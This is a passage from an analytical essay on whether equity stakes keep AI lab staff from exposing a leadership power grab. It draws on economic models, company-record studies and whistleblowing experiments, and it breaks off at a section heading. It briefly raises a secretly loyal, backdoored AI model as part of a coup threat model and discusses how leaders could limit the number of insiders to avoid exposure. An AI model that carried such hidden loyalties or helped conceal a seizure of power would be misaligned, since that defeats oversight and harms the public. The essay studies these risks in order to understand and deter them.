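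The engineer can also wait, an option the inequality leaves out. Bigus and Momsen, in *Whistleblowing*, describe one reason for waiting under American reward schemes. The reward often grows with the damage, so an insider with no rivals for the reward may let a fraud grow before reporting it. Vesting gives lab staff another reason to wait. Suppose the engineer waits a year while another $1 million of stock vests, so that F drops to $3 million. The total cost of disclosure falls from $6.5 million to $5.75 million, but the plan is further along, and disclosure now cuts its chance of success by only 15 points. An engineer with M at $55 million would come out $0.5 million ahead by disclosing at once, but $0.5 million behind by disclosing a year later. Someone who plans to speak up after the next vesting date may therefore find that disclosure is no longer worth it.

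### Wrongs that hurt the company and wrongs that help it

Equity can also encourage reporting. If a colleague is secretly selling the lab's model to a competitor, the theft lowers the value of the engineer's shares. G is then negative, so M − G is larger than M, and the engineer has a financial reason to report the colleague as well as any moral one. Management will probably be grateful, so F and C are close to zero.

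*Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting* (Carpenter, Robbett and Akbar, 2016) tested something close to this with 264 students. They played ten rounds in 66 small firms, each with a manager and three workers. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 8. Each unit of effort cost the worker 5 experimental dollars and earned the firm 25. In some firms, each worker got 12% of the profits. In some, workers could pay 5 dollars to report a lazy colleague to the manager, who could then fine the colleague.

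Workers who shared the profits were more willing to report colleagues who put in little effort. In the last five rounds, when workers had only a fixed wage, their reports were no longer significantly related to how hard the colleague had worked. Average effort was about 2.1 with neither profit sharing nor reporting, 2.8 with reporting alone, 3.8 with profit sharing alone and 4.9 with both.

Each unit of effort that a colleague withheld cost a profit-sharing worker only 3 dollars, while filing a report cost 5 dollars, so money alone would not have produced these reports. Carpenter and colleagues attribute them to reciprocity, meaning that people will pay to punish someone who takes from them. A fairly small stake was enough to make workers feel wronged.

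The experiment is a poor guide to whether staff would expose their boss, because the sums were tiny and the boss wanted the information. But it does show why a lab shouldn't be reassured by frequent internal reports. Staff with equity may readily report theft, sabotage and laziness but say nothing about a plan that would make their shares more valuable. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) reports an experiment closer to that situation, in which employees of simulated firms profited from their manager's offence.

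### What selling shares changes

V counts only unsold stock, so shares the engineer has sold and converted into bank savings or a broad index fund drop out of the inequality. The table applies this to the worked example, assuming the gain from a successful plan is always $2 per $1 of stock held.

| The engineer's position | V | F | G | M must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing sold | $10 million | $4 million | $20 million | $52.5 million |
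| Half the vested stock sold | $7 million | $4 million | $14 million | $42.75 million |
| All the vested stock sold | $4 million | $4 million | $8 million | $33 million |
| Everything vested, nothing sold | $10 million | $0 | $20 million | $37.5 million |
| Everything vested and sold | $0 | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

Vesting and selling shares each weaken an employee's incentive to stay silent, but neither removes it alone. An employee who has sold every vested share can still lose the unvested ones, and one whose shares have all vested still gains from holding them if the plan works. Because of the ban on insider trading, the employee also has to sell before learning of the plan.

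Money outside the lab may even give staff a reason to disclose, because its value depends on working courts and secure property, and a group that seizes a state can take both away. An engineer with $10 million in an index fund and a house has more to fear from a coup than one whose whole fortune is in the company staging it, and M should include that fear.

### When another million matters less

So far, this comparison has treated a dollar as worth the same to everyone, but economists usually assume that extra money matters less the more a person has. They often model this with logarithmic utility, in which well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so doubling a person's wealth adds the same amount of well-being however much they started with.

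Two engineers each hold the $10 million stake from the example, and each would lose $5 million for certain by disclosing (F plus C). The first has another $1 million in savings, so disclosing would cut her wealth from $11 million to $6 million and her utility by ln(11/6), or 0.61. The second has $100 million in savings, so wealth would fall from $110 million to $105 million and utility by ln(110/105), or 0.047, about one-thirteenth of the first engineer's loss in utility.

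Being very rich makes staff more likely to expose a power grab only if their wealth is outside the lab. With logarithmic utility, a given percentage loss hurts equally at any level of wealth. Someone who holds $110 million almost entirely in lab stock, and whose stake would fall by $50 million after a disclosure, would therefore lose as much utility as the engineer who falls from $11 million to $6 million. Anthropic's employees still had most of their equity unsold at the listing, which means many of them are rich in the asset that a disclosure would damage.

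Logarithmic utility also makes the hoped-for gain less attractive. For the engineer with $11 million, winning $20 million adds 1.04 to her utility, which is only 1.7 times what she loses by giving up $5 million, even though $20 million is four times as much money. Counting every dollar equally therefore gives G too much weight compared with F and C.

This may not hold for status. Status is partly about rank, and someone near the top of a lab about to become the most powerful organisation in the world might want the next step up as much as the last one. In Beri and Baker's cases, losing social standing was a deterrent for 47% to 77% of the 30 whistleblowers, while harm to the organisation clearly deterred only two. These whistleblowers did not necessarily hold equity, so the comparison doesn't show whether status matters more than stock, but it does suggest that an employee who no longer needs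 the money can still have a lot to lose. Whether people care less about status as they get richer is a guess.

### Paying subordinates to stay quiet

The engineer's stake has been fixed so far, but leaders decide how much equity people get. Friebel and Guriev worked out how a chief executive would use pay to keep subordinates quiet in *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (2005), the final version of which appeared as *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012).

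In their model, a chief executive runs a company with two divisions. Each division produces 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Outside investors can't see the output, so they value the company by what the chief executive reports. If one division succeeds and the other fails, he can report 2 instead of 1 and sell some of his shares at the inflated price. But the manager of the failed division knows that her output was 0, so she knows that a reported total of 2 is false and can prove it.

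She threatens to talk, and they bargain. Let s be the fraction of the company that the chief executive can sell early and h the fraction he must hold until the truth is known. Her silence raises the value of his early shares by s. The bribe comes out of the company's money, so he bears only the fraction s + h of it and the other shareholders bear the rest. Between them, the two therefore gain s + (1 − s − h) × bribe. If her bargaining power gets her a share γ of that gain, then

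bribe = γs / (1 − γ(1 − s − h))

In a numerical example in the paper, the chief executive can sell 7.8% of the company early and has no long-term stake, and γ is one half. The bribe is 0.072, or 7.2% of what a successful division produces. The chief executive nets the same amount, because the company pays the bribe and the other shareholders bear 92% of it.

Paying a division manager when her division fails is expensive for the company, because it gives her less reason to make the division succeed. Partly for this reason, the company in the example is worth 0.083, compared with 0.5 if the chief executive had held only long-term shares and reported honestly.

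Friebel and Guriev show that a chief executive can keep managers silent without threats or bribes by tying their pay to the short-term share price from the start, which makes them accomplices. He could also promote people who know enough to expose him, or supervise them so loosely that they can steal, since a manager who has been stealing can't easily report her boss without exposing herself.

The paper describes two real cases. Sherron Watkins began her memo to Enron's chairman by asking whether staff who had not got rich in recent years could afford to stay, which fits the theory that people left out of the profits are the ones who complain. Yet she did not insist on telling the public, and the memo stayed inside Enron until the collapse. A laid-off Coca-Cola executive called Whitley asked for $44.4 million, saying the company had fired him for raising concerns about accounting fraud. Coca-Cola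 refused, the case became public and the SEC brought charges. Whitley settled for $100,000, severance pay of $140,000 and $300,000 in legal fees, so a whistleblower's bargaining power can be much weaker in practice than in the model.

Companies also have innocent reasons to give staff stock options, so a generous equity plan is not a sign of a plot. Friebel and Guriev mention that options help to retain employees and that boards wrongly thought options were a cheap way to pay people.

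One of the model's conclusions reverses for an AI lab. Accounting fraud brings an early profit that is lost when the truth comes out, so making executives hold their shares for a long time keeps them honest. In a power grab the profit comes late, so shares that an employee can't sell for years are the strongest reason to want the plan to succeed. Long holding periods, which shareholders rightly like as a protection against fraud, could therefore make staff less willing to expose a coup.

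### How many people know

One person who speaks is enough to expose a power grab, even if nearly everyone else stays quiet. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the standard formula for the chance of exposure. If N people know a secret and each reveals it with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table applies this formula with invented probabilities, assuming that 2% of insiders would speak if they had no stake in the lab's success and 0.5% would if they had one.

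| People who know | Chance of exposure if each speaks with probability 2% | If each speaks with probability 0.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |
| 20 | 33% | 9.5% |

The number of people who know about a power grab affects the chance of exposure at least as much as the stake each of them holds. If their stakes silence three quarters of the potential whistleblowers, the chance of exposure falls by about a third with 200 insiders and by nearly three quarters with 20.

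The longer a secret has to be kept, the more likely it is to come out. If each of the 20 had a 2% chance of speaking each year, there would be an 87% chance of the secret coming out within five years. An earlier paper, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), estimated that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would be exposed within decades, and one of hundreds of thousands in less than half a decade. But if a power grab needs only 20 people and eight months, it could be over before anyone speaks.

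The formula also assumes that each person decides independently, which is doubtful. Employees of one lab hear the same reassurances from the same leaders, watch the same share price and ask each other what to think. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the whole staff believes the leaders' explanation and nobody speaks, and a 50% chance that they don't believe it and each person independently has a 4% chance of speaking. The average is still 2% per person, but the chance of exposure falls, especially in large groups. With 200 insiders it drops from 98% to 50%, and with 20 it drops from 33% to 28%.

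Each insider may also stay silent in the hope that someone else will speak. One person's disclosure benefits everyone who wants the plan stopped, but only that person bears the loss from speaking. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the loss is half as large as the benefit each insider gets from exposure. In the equilibrium where all insiders speak with the same probability, each is indifferent between speaking and staying silent, which requires a 50% chance that all the others stay silent. The chance that somebody speaks then falls from 75% with two insiders to 52% with 20 and 50% with 200. Adding insiders can instead make exposure more likely if one person's disclosure gives others the courage to confirm it.

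Leaders can choose how many people know. In Friebel and Guriev's model, a chief executive who has to pacify one informed manager of middling bargaining power keeps half of the gain from lying. With two he keeps a third, and extending the same rule to ten leaves him 9%, so he does better by telling fewer people. Friebel and Guriev note that members of spy networks and organised crime groups know only their own part, even when the group would work better if they talked to each other. Outside rewards for whistleblowers might lead leaders to tell even fewer people. *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005) argues that rewarding individual employees can deter price-fixing better than rewarding companies, but warns that it may restrict the flow of information between staff.

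The few who do know are likely to be senior, because a plan of this kind needs people with authority over training, security and access. Beri and Baker found that at least a third of the whistleblowers in their sample were executives, and they attribute this to executives' access to information. Senior people also tend to have the most equity. For an executive whose stake is ten times the engineer's (V is $100 million, F is $40 million and G is $200 million), M must exceed $480 million if the other numbers stay the same. The 2% in the table may be roughly right for an average employee and much too high for the 20 people who know about the plan.

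## What company records show about stock options and silence

If a stake makes people less willing to speak up, whistleblowers should be rarer at companies whose staff hold more of the stock. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) tested this in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, using the records of American companies that shareholders had sued for misreporting, or publishing false financial results. Their study of rank-and-file employees, meaning staff below the top executives, is probably still the most direct evidence on the question from real companies.

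The lawsuits came from a Stanford database and date from 1996 to 2011, according to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches. The 784 cases were brought against 663 companies, and the alleged misreporting covered 1,243 company-years, or about 1.6 years per case. The control group was every company without an alleged violation that appeared in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay at large listed companies. A lawsuit doesn't prove misreporting, so some of the 663 companies may have reported honestly, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

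Call and colleagues (2016) measured option grants by the number of shares they covered, as a percentage of all the company's shares. Companies disclose their total grants and those of their top executives, so researchers have to subtract to get the staff figure. In an earlier paper, Kedia had subtracted only the grants of the five best-paid executives. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, object that this method overstates what ordinary staff get. When the sixth-best-paid executive gets a grant, it averages $782,000, hardly less than the fifth's $802,000. If Call and colleagues used the same cutoff, their "rank and file" includes senior managers who would be close to any fraud.

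### Grants before, during and after misreporting

Posner (2016), writing on a law firm's blog, gives the main averages.

| Companies | Options granted to rank-and-file staff, as a share of the company |
| --- | --- |
| No alleged misreporting | 1.62% |
| Alleged misreporting: before it began | 2.17% |
| Alleged misreporting: from its start until discovery | 2.49% |
| Alleged misreporting: after discovery | 1.67% |

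These companies granted 34% more stock options than the controls before they began misreporting, and 54% more while they were misreporting. The gap during the misreporting was 0.87 percentage points, of which 0.55 already existed and only 0.32 was new. This split is rough because the averages don't all cover the same years.

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud*, reports that misreporting companies granted 14% more stock options than companies not accused of wrongdoing. Their grants also rose by roughly that much over their own earlier levels. This second comparison is more telling because it controls for permanent differences between these companies and others.

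After discovery, grants fell by a third, almost to the level of the controls. This would fit with the options having been hush money, because a company has no reason to pay for silence about a secret that is out. But grants could also have fallen because the companies were in trouble and hiring less. Companies with broad option plans tend to be growing fast. In Oyer and Schaefer's sample, their workforce grew by 38% a year, compared with 14% at other companies. A company whose growth is slowing has a motive to fake its results, and once the truth is out it will probably hire fewer people and so grant fewer options.

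### Companies with and without a whistleblower

The more important comparison is between misreporting companies with an employee whistleblower and those without one. Companies with a whistleblower had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at the others. Both figures are lower than the 2.49% in the table, presumably because that average runs until discovery. The gap is proportionally similar when we count all the options staff held, including those from earlier years, which covered 3.47% of the company where there was a whistleblower and 6.14% where there wasn't.

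The companies without a whistleblower had granted 78% more options than those with one. That is a difference between averages, and it can't show how much less likely an employee with more options was to speak up. The group with a whistleblower is also small, at about a tenth of the companies according to Morris, which would be 60 or 70. That is still more than the 26 employee cases in which Dyck and colleagues saw no effect of options in either direction.

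Company size could produce some of this gap. In Oyer and Schaefer's sample, companies with a broad option plan averaged 970 employees, and the others averaged about 10,000. Even if employees were equally likely to speak up with or without options, the larger companies would have many more whistleblowers.

Industry could matter too. Healthcare employees exposed more of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' data, possibly because they could hope for a reward. Technology companies grant a lot of options, but their staff rarely qualify for such a reward. A fair test has to compare companies of similar size in similar industries, which the averages alone don't do.

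### Sloan's objection

In a discussion in the same issue of the journal, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects" and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. For example, companies short of cash may be more likely both to manipulate their results and to pay staff in options, which cost no cash. Or a company may inflate its share price first and then pay staff in options because the overvalued shares make options cheap for the company.

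According to Posner, Call and colleagues concede that their evidence is circumstantial, because they can't observe why an employee did or did not speak.

Sloan's two alternatives explain why misreporting companies would grant more options, but they don't directly explain why, among those companies, the ones that granted more options had fewer whistleblowers. An alternative explanation for that pattern would need to involve something else, such as company size or industry.

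Timing makes the hush-money theory harder to believe. The alleged misreporting lasted about 1.6 years per case, while Oyer and Schaefer found that most option packages took four years to vest fully. Suppose a company whose shares are worth $30 has pushed the price up to $50 and grants options to buy at $50. An employee who knows about the fraud knows these options will be worthless if the truth comes out before they vest. The options would therefore give a reason to stay silent only to someone who expected the fraud to last for years. Options granted before the fraud give an informed employee more to protect, because their purchase price is lower. The difference between 6.14% and 3.47% is therefore better evidence on silence than the newer grants are.

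Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both of Sloan's explanations on 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. They studied earnings management, the often legal use of accounting judgments or business decisions to mislead people about a company's results. They compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for executives' incentives, general changes from year to year, and other factors that affect option grants and earnings management.

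Earnings management increased when rank-and-file staff held more options. The increase came from business decisions, such as selling on overly generous credit or making more goods than the company could sell, and not from bookkeeping. For example, a factory with $1 million of fixed costs that makes and sells 100,000 units has to charge $10 of those costs to each unit. If it makes 125,000 and still sells 100,000, the charge drops to $8, and reported profit rises by $200,000, although the only change is 25,000 more unsold units. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) explains that staff have more opportunity than executives to do this because they work more closely with the company's operations.

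Neither cash shortages nor overvalued shares explained the result, although there was some sign that companies short of cash granted more new options. This answers Sloan on earnings management but not on whistleblowing, which Holderness and colleagues did not study. They also can't tell whether staff started the manipulation or executives ordered it. If staff started it, options did more than keep them quiet about other people's misconduct.

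### What 2.5% of a company comes to per employee

The average company in Oyer and Schaefer's sample was worth $1.66 billion in 1998 and had 5,684 employees. Options on 2.5% of that company's shares would cover $41.5 million of stock, or $7,300 per employee. An option to buy a share at today's price is worth less than the share itself, perhaps half as much, so the average employee would have received about $3,650. On the same assumption, the 0.32% that appeared with the misreporting comes to less than $500 per employee, which would persuade hardly anyone to hide a crime.

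But companies don't spread options evenly. A government survey of 1999 grants found that non-executives earning more than $75,000 were 5.7% of the workforce at workplaces that granted options, and they got 61% of the value. Executives got 31%, and employees earning under $35,000 got 1.6%. So the non-executives earning more than $75,000, who would number 324 at the average company, got about 89% of what all non-executives received.

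The next table shows how much these employees would lose if the share price fell by 20%, the average fall after a fraud came to light in Dyck and colleagues' data. The losses are upper limits, because an option can't lose more dollars than the share it covers.

| Options held by rank-and-file staff | Loss per employee if spread evenly | Loss per well-paid employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.47% of the company (somebody spoke) | $2,000 | $32,000 |
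| 6.14% of the company (nobody spoke) | $3,600 | $56,000 |

For the well-paid group, the difference between the two kinds of company is $24,000 per person. That might sway someone who was already hesitating, but it is small compared with losing a career. It is hard to see how ordinary grants of this size could have had a large effect on whistleblowing at these companies.

The link between options and silence would be easier to explain if leaders had steered the options to the people who knew about the wrongdoing. If ten people split the extra 0.32%, each would get options on $531,000 of shares, which could be a strong reason to stay quiet. The company totals would be the same whether the options went to those ten or were spread across the staff.

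### Oyer's argument that options change little

The economist Paul Oyer doubts that options affect how ordinary employees behave. In his example, cited in Chang (2001), an employee at a multibillion-dollar company creates $1 million of value for shareholders and gets back less than a dollar of it through his options. Oyer (2002), in *Why Do Firms Use Incentives That Have No Incentive Effects?*, offers retention as another reason to grant them. Options gain value when the whole industry does well, which is also when rivals try to hire staff away.

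Oyer and Schaefer worked out what would have to be true if companies granted options to make people work harder. At the largest company in their calculation, a new middle manager got options worth $272,000, or three years' salary, but they covered only 0.00011% of the company. That grant would be the best way to motivate the manager only if it led to extra work that added $63,500 of value a year and that the manager would do for about two cents. Surely the company could reward such easy work in a simpler way.

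This argument is convincing for effort but not for disclosure, because working harder changes a large company's value by a tiny fraction, while exposing a fraud can cut it by a fifth. The same manager would gain about $1.10 from creating $1 million of value and would lose at least $54,000 if a disclosure cut the share price by 20%. Oyer and Schaefer accept that options could work as an incentive where an action greatly affects the company's value, places very little burden on the employee and is very hard for the company to observe. Apart from the burden on one's conscience, keeping quiet about a fraud fits that description well.

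The evidence on effort is also mixed. *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (Hochberg and Lindsey, 2010) found that companies performed better when options gave non-executives stronger incentives, mainly at companies with fewer employees. Oyer had always exempted startups from his argument, calling their options "very strong incentives".

### Evidence from accountants' pay

Nobody seems to have repeated the whistleblower comparison on new data. The nearest later work is on accountants, who are the most likely to notice false accounts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (2022) describes a study of individual pay records from 384 listed American companies between 2000 and 2004, so the researchers didn't have to infer staff pay by subtraction. Companies that paid their accountants well produced more accurate reports. The study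 also found some evidence that reports were worse when more of the accountants' pay depended on profits or the share price. Both patterns were stronger where executives had more to gain from misreporting.

The finding about the level of pay is firmer than the one about profit-linked pay. The abstract of the final version, *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024), presents the first as its main result and omits the second. If both are right, a generous salary and a generous equity grant have opposite effects on the people who check the books, so total pay is a poor predictor of whether they will object. Some researchers expect staff ownership to help. *Keeping them honest?* (2023) presents broad employee ownership as reducing the information gap between managers and shareholders.

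### What carries over to AI labs

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at its listing, close to the 5,684 at the average company in the calculation above. At the misreporting companies where nobody spoke up, staff would have held options on about $18,000 of shares each. Anthropic's staff held options and stock units worth $43.9 million each, roughly 2,400 times as much, or more than 1,000 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

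The company records make it more likely that larger stakes are associated with less disclosure at AI labs too. But they can't show how much less, because typical holdings at these companies were far smaller. An effect that is barely noticeable at $18,000 could be overwhelming at $43.9 million, or it could level off once people have more money than they can spend. The records also provide little evidence on whether a reward would offset the stake, because the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, took effect only in August 2011, according to Posner, near the end of the study period.

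One of the study's authors overstated the evidence in telling the Wall Street Journal that "Companies compensate you for not speaking up". *On the Use of Option Grants as a Retention Tool* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) describes how companies also grant options to stop staff from taking their knowledge to rivals. AI labs that compete for the same researchers have the same innocent motive.

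## What experiments show about reporting wrongdoing one profits from

Companies that grant many stock options differ from other companies in size, industry and growth, so researchers can't isolate from company records how a stake affects an employee's decision to report wrongdoing. In an experiment, they can randomly choose who profits. They also see every decision, including decisions to stay silent, which outside an experiment never reach a court or a newspaper.

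### Players who gain, lose or are unaffected

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants*, put 505 people at a German university into groups of five. Each player started with 100 points. Player A could leave the points as they were or take 40 from C, keeping 20 and giving 20 to B. D and E had 100 points either way.

B, C and D learned what A had done, but E did not. Each of the three decided whether to tell E, at a cost of 6 points, and the computer picked one of them whose decision counted. E could then take points away from A for free. The instructions avoided words like "misconduct", but the players seem to have seen changing the split as misconduct. When there was no incentive to report, only 6% of the A players changed it, and the E players took away 66 points on average for changing it, compared with 15 for leaving it alone.

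Other groups played the same game with a reward for reporting, a fine for staying silent, or a plain instruction that B, C and D were obliged to inform E. The table gives the share who would report the switch.

| Condition | Gained 20 points (B) | Unaffected (D) | Lost 40 points (C) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No incentive | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Instruction to report | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 44% | 88% | 100% |
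| Reward of 50 points | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points for silence | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 89% | 100% |

With no incentive, most victims reported, but only 2 of the 17 players who gained and 3 of the 17 unaffected players did. That difference is too small to be evidence that profiting keeps people quiet. Most of the unaffected players also kept quiet, though they had nothing to be grateful for.

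When the reward for reporting was 10 points, 88% of unaffected players reported the wrongdoing, but only 44% of those who had profited from it did (p = 0.02). Reporting cost 6 points, so a reporter came out 4 points ahead in any role. Something other than money must therefore have held back the players who had profited, presumably reluctance to hurt a person who had just done them a favour. When the reward was 50 points, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

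A fine of 10 points created the same financial incentive, since silence cost 4 points more than reporting, but it led 87% of the gainers to report. Schmolke and Utikal suggest that people dislike risk, or mind losing money more than missing out on it. They also point out that such fines are hard to use in practice, because an authority that needs whistleblowers usually doesn't know who kept quiet. The plain instruction raised reporting among gainers from 12% to 47%. That result is only weakly significant, but giving an instruction costs almost nothing.

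A further experiment with 364 people varied whether the player who received the report had gained from the misconduct, lost from it or been unaffected. Recipients who had gained took only 8 points from the culprit on average, compared with 62 for unaffected recipients and 73 for those who had lost. Potential reporters had expected the recipients who gained to take 45. Among victims, 76% would report to a fellow victim, but only 44% to an unaffected recipient and 41% to one who had gained. Among players who had gained, between 12% and 19% would report, whoever the recipient was.

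If managers and directors with equity behave like these recipients, a lab employee who reports a power grab internally may get very little response. Like the players, the employee may not foresee this.

### Reporting a manager who broke the law for the firm

The experiment by Butler and colleagues, with 471 students in California, looks more like a workplace. Each firm had a manager and two employees, and six other students in each session played the public. Members of a firm first earned money together in team tasks, which the researchers included to create some loyalty.

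The employees then solved addition problems. Each correct answer earned them 2 units (one dollar) and added another unit to a firm fund, which could reach 24 units. Half of the fund went to the manager and a quarter to each employee. The manager could double the fund by solving harder problems or by "breaking the law", which cost each member of the public 2 units. An employee could report this, which cost the employee 5 units and the manager 14.

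The researchers varied three things. Some reporters got a reward of 10 units, which left them 5 units ahead. In some sessions, the public knew that the law-breaking cost them money. In some sessions, each member of the public could send the reporter a smiling, frowning or neutral face.

| What the public knew and could do | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
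| Unaware of the harm, could not respond | 19% | 59% |
| Unaware of the harm, could send a face | 9% | 40% |
| Aware of the harm, could not respond | 23% | 21% |
| Aware of the harm, could send a face | 18% | 57% |

Overall, about 33% of employees would report. Pooled across conditions, the rates are 17% without a reward and 46% with one. The 17% is close to the 12% rate among participants who gained from the wrongdoing in Schmolke and Utikal's game, even though the two games were framed very differently.

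The faces did not affect anyone's pay, but they seem to have affected reporting. When the public did not know it had been harmed, the prospect of being judged lowered reporting by about 16 percentage points. When the public did know, it raised reporting by about the same amount, but only if there was also a reward. Butler and colleagues think employees expected to be seen as snitches when the harm was invisible and as heroes when people could see it. A secretly loyal AI model would do no visible harm until somebody used it, so an engineer who exposed one before then might expect to be seen as a snitch.

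The reward had no effect when the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. Perhaps being paid displaced a moral motive that was stronger when the harm was known. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and with only 22 and 24 employees in those two conditions, the result could be due to chance.

There is also some direct evidence of loyalty. Employees who owed more of their earnings in the team tasks to their teammates were less willing to report the manager later. When the ratio of the team's score to the employee's own score rose by one, the chance of reporting fell by roughly 15 percentage points. Schmolke and Utikal describe a consistent result from an experiment by Waytz and colleagues (2013), in which people the researchers had led to endorse fairness were more willing to report than people led to endorse loyalty.

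### The reporter keeps the gain

Neither design includes the loss that matters most at an AI lab, which is the loss of the reporter's own share of the gains. In Schmolke and Utikal's game, only player A can be punished. If B reports, B keeps the 20 points from A's misconduct, minus the cost of reporting. In Butler and colleagues' game, only the manager is penalized, and the employees keep their share of the doubled fund.

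An employee who solves all 12 problems in a firm with a full fund earns 30 units if nobody doubles the fund and 36 if the manager illegally doubles it. If she reports him and gets no reward, she ends up with 31, still slightly more than if the fund had never been doubled.

These experiments therefore measure how reluctant people are to report someone who has benefited them. They do not measure the fear of losing a stake, which a lab engineer might also feel.

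Schmolke and Utikal's game could easily be changed to make B return the 20 points after reporting. Reporting would then cost B 26 points instead of 6, and the 10-point reward that persuaded 44% of gainers to report would leave B 16 points worse off. Surely fewer would report, but the existing results can't show how many fewer.

An earlier experiment by Reuben and Stephenson (2013) is closer to the lab case. As Butler and colleagues describe it, participants could report a team member they had seen cheating, knowing that the whole group would be penalized. Reporters shared in the loss, but it was a group penalty in a game, not the loss of equity they had spent years earning.

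### Experiments that vary the stock itself

In *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, Rose, Brink and Norman (2018) asked managers to imagine holding either restricted stock, which they could not yet sell, or stock they could sell at any time. Managers with restricted stock were more likely to report wrongdoing if a large reward was available. Without one, restricted stock could make them less likely to report.

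A manager who can sell his stock can get out without accusing anybody. If he can't sell, he will share in the loss if the fraud comes out, so he has a reason to keep it hidden, and perhaps only a large reward would make up for his loss. Like restricted stock, the unvested and locked-up shares of AI lab staff can't be sold yet. If the result carries over, a large reward could influence these employees a lot, but without one they might be especially unlikely to report wrongdoing.

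In *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people, mostly managers and executives, who had received stock options from an employer. The participants read about a department manager who discovers that a more senior manager is recording expenses as assets, which makes profits look higher. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay.

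The researchers varied when a quarter of the options would vest (the next day or in four years) and the price at which the holder could buy shares ($20 or $40). The share price was $30, so only the $20 options were worth exercising. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

| When the first options vest | Option price $20 | Option price $40 |
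| --- | --- | --- |
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People with valuable options about to vest had the highest score for willingness to report, whereas they should have had the lowest if options bought silence. Scheetz and colleagues explain this with the psychological theory that people think more concretely about things that are close and more abstractly about things that are distant. On their account, both kinds of thinking can favour reporting, because an employee with something valuable at hand wants to stop the damage to the company at once, while one with nothing at hand has room to think about morality.

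The data hardly support such an elaborate explanation. Together, vesting and option price accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the answers. Their combined effect is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in one direction (p = 0.034). The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07. When first asked whether the options were a large part of the manager's pay, 29% of the participants answered wrongly. They all got it right after rereading, but they can't have been thinking mainly about the incentive.

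The study also had a comparison group of 216 people whose scenario involved no options. They scored 5.85 on average and the option holders scored 5.69, which is not a significant difference. Scheetz and colleagues take this as support for Sloan's doubts that options silence employees. This support is weak because the comparison group was recruited separately, had a larger share of men, and had less work experience.

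The anonymous hotline matters even more when applying the result to AI labs, because a manager who reports anonymously and stays anonymous keeps the job and the unvested options. In the worked example, losing equity through dismissal was one of the engineer's two largest reasons to stay silent, and this scenario mostly removes it.

### Selling before reporting

Scheetz and colleagues asked the participants whose options were about to vest what they would do with their stock if they discovered the accounting problem. Of these, 65% said they would sell, and 85% of those asked recognized that this was insider trading. They were evenly split on whether they would sell before or after reporting.

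People who planned to sell were no more likely to say they would report. This is evidence against the idea that people with valuable options close to vesting were so willing to report because they expected to sell first, and so would lose nothing when the price fell.

Participants were also about as likely to say they would sell when the option price was $40, even though exercising the option and selling the share at $30 would lose them $10. They may have been thinking of other shares, or felt that people should get out of a company with false accounts. Either way, their answers did not follow the scenario's incentives very closely.

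Employees could still plausibly want to sell their shares before reporting wrongdoing, and this would matter at an AI lab. If they can't legally or practically sell, they may delay reporting until they can. Those who sell first expose themselves to prosecution, which gives them a new reason to keep quiet about when they learned of the wrongdoing.

### Why the stock results point in different directions

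*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), a later study by the same researchers, found that people in public companies were more willing to report wrongdoing when their restricted stock took longer to vest, while people in private companies were more willing when it vested sooner. Taken literally, this would mean that longer vesting encourages disclosure at Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, and discourages it at OpenAI, which is still private.

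The same contract could encourage or discourage reporting, depending on how likely an employee thinks it is that the wrongdoing will come out anyway. Suppose a manager holds $100,000 of shares that vest in four years. Reporting a fraud now would lower the share price by 20% and cost her $20,000. If she stays silent, the fraud grows, and later exposure would lower the price by 60%. If she thinks there is a 50% chance of exposure before her shares vest, silence costs her $30,000 on average, so she is better off reporting. If she thinks the chance is 10%, silence costs her only $6,000 on average, so she is better off keeping quiet.

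An employee whose shares vested tomorrow could sell them before the fraud came out, so she would lose almost nothing by staying silent. Longer vesting therefore encourages reporting among people who expect the fraud to come out anyway, but not among those who expect it to stay hidden. An experiment that averages over both groups could find that longer vesting increases reporting, reduces it, or has no effect.

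The studies also differ in whether people could sell their equity and in the size of the reward, which makes their results harder to compare. Much of the disagreement could also be random variation, since the effects of vesting and option price in Scheetz and colleagues' data are so small. These studies don't establish that equity reliably discourages or encourages reporting.

Employees would also lose the incentive to report early if they expected the wrongdoing to raise the value of their shares, as a successful power grab might.

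### Reporting colleagues instead of leaders

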